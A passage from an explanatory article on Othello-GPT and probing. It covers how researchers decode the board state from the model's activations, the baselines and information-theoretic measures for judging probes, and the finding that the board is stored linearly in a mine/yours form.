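# World models found by probing: Othello-GPT and whether models use what probes find

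## Othello, the model trained on it, and what a probe is

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that takes a list of moves from the board game Othello and predicts the next move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to study how language models acquire their abilities. Language models are trained only to predict the next word or symbol in a sequence, yet they pick up other abilities, such as writing basic code. One explanation is that they store surface statistics, a very long list of correlations among the symbols that doesn't represent the process that produced them. The other is that they learn a model of that process. The difference matters in practice because correlations that hold in the training data can fail on new kinds of input.

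The question is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the process that produces a newspaper article. With a board game, the process is the game, its hidden state is the position on the board, and a short program can compute that position exactly from the moves. Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained language models on chess games in 2021 and found that the predictions seemed to follow the board. The same year, Li, Nye and Andreas found that models of English contain traces of the situation a text describes. Othello is simpler than chess, but it still has roughly 10^58 possible games, far too many to memorise.

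### The rules, and a game of three moves

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Play starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reduces legality to three rules. It must be the player's turn, the square must be empty, and the new disc must flank the opponent. A disc flanks the opponent when it encloses an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All the enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves. Whoever has more discs wins.

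In this example of flipping, the columns run from a to h starting at the left, and the rows run from 1 to 8 starting at the top. White starts with discs on d4 and e5, and Black with discs on e4 and d5. Black opens at d3 and flips the white disc on d4, which is trapped between d3 and d5. White replies at c5 and flips the disc on d5, which is trapped between c5 and e5. Black then plays b6 and flips the disc White just placed on c5, which is trapped on the diagonal between b6 and d4.

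| Move | Disc that flips | d4 | d5 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | white | black | empty |
| Black d3 | d4 | black | black | empty |
| White c5 | d5 | black | white | white |
| Black b6 | c5 | black | white | black |

The written record of this game is "d3, c5, b6". The squares d4 and d5 don't appear in it, although the discs on both have changed colour. The record lists c5 as a move by White, but the disc there has since flipped to black. White can now play b5 because the black disc on c5 lies between b5 and White's disc on d5. The move would be illegal if c5 were still white.

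So the list of moves fixes the board without stating it. Whether a square is occupied follows at once from the list, since a disc never leaves the board. Its colour depends on every flip since someone placed it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, a study of models trained on several variants of the game, write Othello as a starting board $B_0$, a legality rule $V$ and an update rule $U$. With $m_t$ for the move at turn $t$,

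$$B_t = U(m_t, B_{t-1}),$$

and the legal next moves are $V(B_t)$. A player who wanted the board after thirty moves would apply $U$ thirty times. Whether a network trained on the list alone does anything of the kind is the matter in dispute.

### Othello-GPT

The network is a very small transformer, the design behind current language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues started it from random weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). Each token is only an index, so the input doesn't show which squares are neighbours or that the squares form a grid.

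The model looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each move in the list and passes it through the layers. In each layer, an attention step with 8 parallel heads brings in information from earlier positions in the list, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name residual stream for this running vector. Because layers add to it, information from an early layer can remain available to all the later ones. Most Othello experiments examine the activation $x_t^l$, which is the value of the residual stream after layer $l$ at position $t$. It can depend only on moves up to and including move $t$.

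After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at each position into 60 scores, which become probabilities for the next move. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the move that actually came next. This is the only training signal, and it doesn't include the board, the colours or the rules, or reward good play as such.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games. They describe the games as uniform draws from the leaves of the game tree, while later papers describe them as games in which each side picks at random among its legal moves. These two methods would give somewhat different mixtures of games, but neither adds strategy to the data. Under random play, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability, so the model only has to work out which moves are legal. They trained a second version on championship games between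 human experts, holding back a fifth of the 140,526 games for validation.

A model's error rate is the share of steps, in games outside the training set, at which its most probable move was illegal. The rate was 0.01% for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked the released synthetic model on 1,000 fresh random games and found 34 illegal top moves in 58,992 positions. The model did worse just after a pass, where 1.33% of its top moves were illegal. The transcript leaves passes out, so at those points the model has to infer whose turn it is from the position. Checking only the top move is also a lenient test, because a model can rank a legal move first and still give probability to illegal ones. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and found that the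 total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Near-perfect legality also requires a lot of data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same two collections. With two million random synthetic games, the top predicted move was still illegal 7.6% to 16.6% of the time, depending on the model. With the full synthetic set, the rate fell below 0.1% for all seven. Their GPT-2 model had a lower error rate on the much smaller championship set (5.6%) than on two million synthetic games (10.4%), presumably because expert games stay within a narrow part of what the rules allow, so error rates from the two collections are not directly comparable.

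### Could the model have memorised the games?

Twenty million games are a tiny fraction of the 10^58 possible games, so the network is unlikely to be recalling games it memorized. Li and colleagues tested this by generating a new training set of 20 million games that left out one of Black's four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. They then trained the network again from scratch. On sequences absent from its training data, its top move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

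They raise the objection that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards in the test may have occurred in training too. They answer that the network receives only moves, so a stored sequence would not help with a different sequence that ends in the same position. The four openings are also rotations or reflections of one another, so every missing game has a symmetric counterpart among the possible training games. But the counterpart consists of different tokens, and the network starts with no information about which tokens correspond.

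The test rules out recall of whole games, but not everything people mean by surface statistics. A network might hold many local heuristics, each tied to a few squares and usually right, which together produce legal moves in games it has never seen. Researchers can't distinguish that network from one that tracks the whole board by legality scores alone, so they have to look at the activations.

### Probes

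The usual tool is a probe, a separate classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property that the researcher has chosen. Here the property is the content of one square. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it is

$$p(x_t^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_t^l),$$

where $W$ is a table of 3 by 512 weights. Each row of $W$ gives a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and the softmax turns the three sums into probabilities for black, white and empty. A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between, so that it can pick out combinations of activations that no single weighted sum would catch. A full reading of the board takes 64 such classifiers, one for each square.

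To train the probes, Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on many partial games and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. An ordinary program played out the same moves to get the true boards. The researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the pairs of activations and boards and measured errors on the other 20%. All this happens after the model's training is over, as Freeborn (2026) stresses in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. The model stays frozen, and the probe plays no part in how it predicts moves. The researchers supply the colours and the grid through the probe's labels.

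The probe has to be simple for its accuracy to be good evidence about the model. A sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the flips from a record of the moves and report a perfect board, even if the model had not worked them out. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but that figure has to be compared with the error rate a probe could reach without the model's computation.

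### Two senses of "world model"

Researchers often say that a successful probe has found a world model, but the phrase causes confusion because it already had an established meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and reward. In that field, a world model predicts consequences. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which gave the idea much of its current popularity, splits an agent into a large network that learns to compress and predict its surroundings and a small controller that uses the first network to perform a task. The designers of such a system decide where the world model sits, so nobody has to search for it.

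The Othello literature uses "world model" in a representational sense. Chawla and colleagues describe it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. For Othello-GPT that state is the current board, so an accurate record of where the pieces are would be enough. The planning sense also requires trying out moves in advance and comparing where they lead, as a chess program does when it searches ten moves ahead.

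Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn the representational sense into a definition. Let $w$ be the state of the world, here a game in progress, and $\alpha(w)$ what the network receives, here the list of moves. Let $f_1$ be the part of the network up to some layer, and $\varphi(w)$ a simplified description of the world, here the board. The layer contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$ such that

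$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

The function $g$ is the probe. In practice the equality need only hold to a good approximation.

This alone would include trivial cases, so they add conditions. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. It is "emergent" only if no such function could compute it from the output, since a network whose output already gives the state of the board would have to represent it. It is "causal" if some aspect of the network's output depends on it. Othello suits the first condition well because the colour of a square is in general not a linear function of the moves.

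Under this definition, whether a network has a world model depends on how it works, not on how often it is right. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of all move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Some researchers instead test for world models through behaviour alone, which is one reason two papers can reach opposite conclusions about similar networks.

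### Five claims of increasing strength

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story to show why the Othello result is appealing. An unseen listener overhears your game and calls out next moves, which are nearly always legal. Later you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches the position in your game. You conclude that the listener must be keeping track of the board and using it to choose its calls. The seeds alone support only the first part of that conclusion, because the listener might be choosing its calls some other way.

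*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: the model's behaviour, what a probe can decode, and what happens when researchers edit the activations. Later experiments require finer distinctions about what happens inside the model. Five claims need to be distinguished, because evidence for one may not settle the next.

1. The board is decodable. A probe can predict it from the activations. This is compatible with the model making no use of it: Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a layer with two parts, where one part contains the world model and the later computation looks only at the other.

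2. The board is stored in a particular form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well once the labels say whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours") in place of black or white. A claim about form is more specific than a claim that some probe succeeds, and it tells researchers which directions in the activations to change.

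3. Editing the board changes the output. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe reported a different disc on one square, and the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

4. The model uses the board in ordinary operation. Here nobody interferes, and the claim is that the output depends on the decodable board through the model's own later layers. Freeborn treats successful edits as evidence for this kind of dependence. They are evidence, but an edit shows how the later layers respond to a change that a researcher has imposed, which need not match what drives them when the model runs undisturbed.

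5. The model treats the board as one coherent world. If two orders of play lead to the same position with the same player to move, the same continuations should be open after both. Cao and colleagues point to work by Vafa and colleagues in which the synthetic model largely met this standard and the championship model did not: after one opening it predicted a next move that it rejected after another opening, although the board was the same.

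## What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy on new examples measures how decodable a property is, and it depends on the type of probe, the labels and the amount of training data. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the model represents the property. A high score alone doesn't show this, because the probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or a much simpler property may account for most of the score. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe's accuracy with baselines.

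### Error rates by layer

Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer of three networks: the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games, the one trained on championship games, and a network of the same design with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got wrong when classifying them as black, white or empty.

| Layer | Linear, random | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, random | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
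|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

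No linear probe had an error rate below 20%. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the synthetic model after layer 7, but their error rate on the random network stayed near 26%. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so the gaps are not noise.

A probe can get an error rate of about 26% by identifying which squares are occupied and guessing the colour of each disc at random. Occupancy is easy to learn because it is a linear function of the moves. Averaged over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, and the guesses would be wrong on half of them, or about 26.5% of all squares. A probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 52.95%. A footnote gives 47%, which is the accuracy of always predicting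 "empty", not the error.)

The random network's error rates are close to that figure. Li and colleagues attribute its better-than-chance results to information about the moves that survives even random weights, but the error rates suggest that probes can extract little from the network beyond occupancy. Colour is the difficult part, and on the synthetic model the best nonlinear probe misclassifies at most about 3% of occupied squares.

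The error of nonlinear probes falls substantially with depth only in the trained networks. In the synthetic model, it falls at every layer up to the seventh, as expected if the network computes the board gradually, then rises at the eighth, whose output feeds into the move scores. Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long their contents had gone unchanged. Medium-sized probes did best on squares that had been stable for some moves, but not for very long. They infer that the network takes time to register a change and later partly loses that information.

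### Could the probe be doing the work?

In the same experiments, probes with more hidden units were more accurate. A larger probe may find information that a smaller one misses, or it may itself compute more of the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random label for each distinct word and applied it wherever that word occurred. These labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

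A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammatical labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer therefore raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the real labels barely changed and selectivity rose to 16.6.

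Selectivity can also differ widely where accuracy barely does. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input, but the selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6. The lower selectivity suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, so the similar accuracies may understate what training the second layer achieved.

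A control task guards against only the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. One control therefore assigned the same random label to all activations from a given step, and another shuffled the real labels within each step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The move number could provide a similar shortcut in Othello, because it determines how many squares are still empty.

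Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both a probe's score and the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. An accurate probe shortens the message because labels it predicts confidently take few bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, and a complicated one takes many bits to send.

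One of their two methods, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of $n_1$ labels without any compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total length in bits is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

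where $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ is its label, and $q_{b-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $b$ gives to that label. If a simple pattern links activations to labels, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks cost little.

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control labels. The online code was 96 kilobits long for parts of speech and 515 for the control labels. The other method, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for that task was still longer. Description length also distinguished trained networks from random ones, though less sharply. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network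 and 95.7% for the random one, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

Control tasks assume that a probe's accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone, which some researchers dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored 74.48% on random labels, even though the paper's other evidence suggested the method was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption because activations would also contribute to such a score if they made words easy to identify.

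Li and colleagues compared Othello-GPT with a randomly initialized network. If a nonlinear probe could work out which discs had been flipped from any record of the moves, it should have succeeded on the random network too. It didn't, so the 1.7% error on the trained network depends on something that training put into the activations. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining calculation the probe did. Training might have produced a clear record of the moves, which a random network scrambles, without fully working out the board, and the probe's hidden layer might then have completed the calculation.

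*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, distinguishes between a property that can be computed from a model's activations and one that is encoded in them. It cites a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary algorithm. The survey recommends the simplest probe that works. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so it can do much less of the computation itself.

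### The moves already determine the board

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic problem. Suppose the purpose of a probe is to find out how much information the activations contain about a property. The standard measure is mutual information. For the board $B$ and an activation $x$, it is

$$I(B;x) = H(B) - H(B \mid x),$$

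where $H(B)$ is the uncertainty about the board in advance and $H(B \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $x$ is known. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that processing a signal can't increase its information about anything else. The network computes $x$ from the list of moves $M$, so

$$I(B;x) \le I(B;M) = H(B).$$

The equality on the right holds because the moves determine the board. The input already contains all the information about the board, so the model's eight layers can't add any.

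They don't remove any either, provided that different lists of moves always produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this about language models because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved it for standard transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the starting weights are random, the probability that two different inputs share the same activation at their last position is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no matching activations. In principle, then, even the random Othello network preserves the whole board, although probes on it get a quarter of the squares wrong.

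Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe can teach researchers about language but not about the network. In Othello, a perfect probe would likewise only confirm that the moves determine the board. Pimentel and colleagues also reject Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may have "just learned the task". They argue that, in terms of mutual information, learning the task is the same as finding the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

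The argument is sound, but it is a better objection to mutual information as a measure of representation than to probing itself. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition that takes account of the limits of whoever is making the prediction. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors allowed, for instance all linear ones. The usable information is

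$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid x),$$

where the two terms are the lowest average prediction losses that any member of $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without $x$ and with it. The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

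When the set of predictors is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text does, although the decrypted text is more useful to anyone who can't break the code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about activations. If they encode a property in a highly nonlinear form, they may contain a lot of information about it but little that a linear predictor can use.

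A probe can show how accessible information is in a network's activations. The list of moves determines the colours of the discs, but working them out requires replaying the game. If the network has already computed the flips, a probe too simple to compute them can still predict the colours correctly. Linear accessibility is especially interesting because the later layers of a transformer also begin by rescaling the residual stream and taking weighted sums of it. Information that a linear probe can extract is therefore in a form that those layers could use directly. Description length instead measures accessibility by how complex a probe has to be, or how much data it needs, to extract the information.

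How accessible a property is to a probe also depends on the labels. Li and colleagues inferred from their linear probes' results that any board representation in the model did not have a simple linear form. But linear probes reach about 99% accuracy on the same model with mine/yours labels, so the earlier probes had failed because of their labels. Barez and colleagues warn against treating a low score as evidence that a model does not encode a property.

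### How much of the score needs no flips?

A probe can get many squares right without any information about flips. After the three-move game d3, c5, b6, a record of each disc's original colour, including the four starting discs, would be wrong about c5, d4 and d5, which have flipped. The other 61 squares would be correct, 57 of them because they are empty, giving an accuracy of 95% without accounting for the flips that make Othello difficult to track. This accuracy falls as the board fills up and more discs change colour.

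Garg proposes measuring probes against what such simple information can achieve. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor reaches from a chosen summary of the input. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

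A value of 0 means the probe does only as well as the simple summary, and 1 means it recovers everything the summary leaves out. The value is negative if the probe does worse than the summary.

*Conditional probing* (2021) contains a forerunner of the floor. It measures how much activations improve a prediction when the probe already has a baseline. Garg adds the ceiling, which matters when the data change. In one of Garg's experiments, a small transformer learned to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new kind of data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but $U$ rose slightly. The probe's score alone would have suggested that the representation had broken down.

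In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg calculated floors from three summaries, each containing everything in the one before. The smallest has only the move number and the location of the square. The next adds whether either player moved there in the last four turns, which one did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The fullest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg trained the predictors and the probes on positions from the same 1,000 random games.

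| Summary | Floor for black/white labels | $U$, nonlinear black/white probe | $U$, linear black/white probe | $U$, linear mine/yours probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| With recent moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| With disc placement | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The floor of 0.80 is the placement summary's accuracy across all squares. About 46% of the squares in the sample are empty, and the summary identifies all of them. It predicts the right colour for 64% of occupied squares, which gives $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.64$, or about 0.80.

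The nonlinear black/white probe had an accuracy of 0.892, so

$$U = \frac{0.892 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.46,$$

or 0.45 before rounding the floor. It recovers a little under half of what the flips add. The linear black/white probe scored 0.745, which is below the floor, so a record of who played where predicts the board better than this probe does. The linear mine/yours probe scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.81 for its own labels, and it recovers 92% of the headroom. This is strong evidence that the activations contain the results of the flips in an accessible form.

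The 45% is probably too low. Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than those of Li and colleagues, and Garg describes the resulting values of $U$ as lower bounds. Against Garg's floor, the original nonlinear probe's accuracy of 98.3% would give a $U$ of about 0.9, and the best original linear probe's 79.6% would give about zero. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different positions and more data might have raised the floor as well. But it suggests that Garg's nonlinear probe had a modest result more because it lacked training data than because of the network. The linear black/white probe does no better than disc placement on either set of figures.

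The result also depends on what the summary includes. Garg points out that a summary with rough rules for guessing flips would raise the floor and lower $U$. A high $U$ above the placement floor shows that the activations reflect the flips accurately, but the network could have computed them with general rules or with many local heuristics.

None of these measures tests whether the model uses the board. The activations after layer 6, for example, depend only on the moves and the first six layers. If someone replaced the last two layers with random ones, the model would stop predicting legal moves, but every probe on layer 6 would score the same.

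## The form in which the board is stored

The linear probes of Li and colleagues failed because they used black/white labels. Nanda and colleagues probed the same network, the one trained on synthetic games, with mine/yours labels, which describe each disc relative to the player about to move. In their tests, linear probes never scored above 75.0% with black/white labels but reached 99.6% with mine/yours labels.

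The table gives accuracy in percent at eight successive points in the network, on games the probes were not trained on. The last column comes from a separate experiment on flips.

| Point | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours | Linear, flipped or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
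| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

The first row probably compares probes from two different places in the network. The black/white probes there do hardly better than guessing each square's most common state at that move number, which is right 61.8% of the time. That suggests they were given only the vector for the latest move, before any layer had processed it. No probe could reach 90.9% from that vector, so the columns may be offset by one layer. That offset is far too small to explain the gap between 75% and 99%.

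The linear black/white probes extracted little about colour, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. On average, 53% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours would score $0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.5$, or about 73%. To reach 75%, it would need the right colour for only 53% of discs. By the same calculation, the best linear probe of Li and colleagues got about 62% of discs right, no better than a record of who placed each disc. A mine/yours probe with 99.6% accuracy gets more than 99% of discs right.

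### Colour as a product

The labels matter this much because a disc's colour combines two facts: whose disc it is, and whose turn it is. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $\tau$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Then

$$c = m\tau.$$

| Owner | Player to move | $m$ | $\tau$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
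| mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $\tau$ along two separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, $am + b\tau + k$, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$, and adding these gives $k > 0$. The two white cases require $a - b + k < 0$ and $-a + b + k < 0$, and adding these gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

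A linear probe could get three of the four cases right. But if the four cases are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with both $m$ and $\tau$, and the training loss is lowest when the probe gives both variables zero weight and each colour a probability of one half. This matches the near-random 53%. A hidden layer can multiply the two variables, so the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues probably succeeded by reading the same mine/yours code and multiplying it by $\tau$.

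The argument also works in reverse. Since $m = c\tau$, if a network stored absolute colour and the player to move along separate directions, a linear probe could easily read black/white but not mine/yours. Probing shows the opposite pattern, so Othello-GPT stores ownership linearly rather than absolute colour.

The player to move usually depends only on whether the move number is odd or even, and Nanda and colleagues assigned their labels that way. But after a pass, the same colour moves twice in a row, so Cao and colleagues replayed each game to find out whose turn it was. With those labels, a linear probe scored 99.4% after the sixth layer.

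Mine/yours coding suits the task because the flanking rule is the same for both colours, so the later layers need only one version of it. Black/white coding would require two versions and a way to choose between them. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that alternate between even and odd positions, so that each collects only one player's moves, which fits mine/yours coding.

They take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", because black and white had seemed the obvious labels. Their example is a network that computes gravity, with a neuron that represents the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. "Linear" always means linear in some chosen variable. The choice of variable still matters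 in practice for Othello-GPT. Its residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, so researchers can split any weighted sum of the stream's components into contributions from each layer, and they can change a disc's owner by adding a vector.

### Which discs have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't change on a given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore reported F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms. F1 rises from 74.8 at the first point to 97.1 at the sixth (last column of the table).

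In the three-move game d3, c5, b6, the last move flips c5 from white to black. Before that move, Black is to play and the white disc on c5 is "yours". Afterwards, White is to play and the disc is still "yours", because it is now black. The disc on d4 stays black, but its label changes from "mine" to "yours". When the turn passes to the other player, discs that have just flipped keep their labels and all the others change theirs. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" for the next player, but so are many discs that haven't, so a probe can't identify flipped discs from ownership alone.

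Othello-GPT encodes the difference between the previous board and the current one. Nanda and colleagues had not expected this, because a network with only eight layers can't apply the flips of up to 60 moves one after another. They regard the encoding as a clue to how the network works out the rest of the board, and found that subtracting the direction that represents a flipped piece also changes the predicted moves.

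### Squares and owners as separate parts

A linear probe gives each square three scores, but only the differences between scores affect its answer, so the probe depends on two directions in the activations for each square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps another linear copy of the board elsewhere. The researchers trained mine/yours probes on 50,000 games and got 99.4% accuracy. They then deleted each square's two directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they equate with random guessing. Always answering "empty" would get nearly half of ordinary squares right, so the 33% figure presumably weights the three possible contents equally. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, though the test would not have detected a nonlinear one.

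A linear probe for the whole board learns 192 directions separately, one for each combination of a square and its state (mine, yours or empty). The method doesn't link "c5 is mine" to "c5 is yours", which concerns the same square, or to "d4 is mine", which concerns the same owner. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for these links.

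They used an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a neural network. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, and each possible content $c$ (mine, yours or empty) has a vector $f_c$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other binds a content to a square, and adding up the results for all 64 squares gives a single matrix for the board:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top},$$

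where $y(s)$ is the content of square $s$. The probe estimates this matrix from an activation $x$ with a learned linear map $M$, then scores each possible content of each square as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} M(x) f_c.$$

After training fixes the vectors, the probe's output is still a weighted sum of the activations. It is therefore a linear probe whose 192 directions must be built from shared parts.

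With 52 numbers in each square vector and two in each content vector, this probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for an ordinary linear probe for the board. Both reach about 99% accuracy. In the content vectors, one direction mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and another separates "mine" from "yours". If the square vectors have 64 numbers, each square can have its own entry, and the probe is just the linear probe in another form. With fewer than 64, the squares have to share entries. Even so, when Lee and colleagues used 56, the resulting directions closely resembled those of independently trained linear probes.

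A saving in parameters might only mean that the linear probes contain redundancy. To check, Lee and colleagues reduced an ordinary linear probe to its 80 most important dimensions, which gave it about as many parameters as the new probe, and its accuracy dropped to 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because it passes each activation through $52 \times 2 = 104$ numbers rather than 80 and was trained under its constraint from the start, whereas the linear probe was reduced after training.

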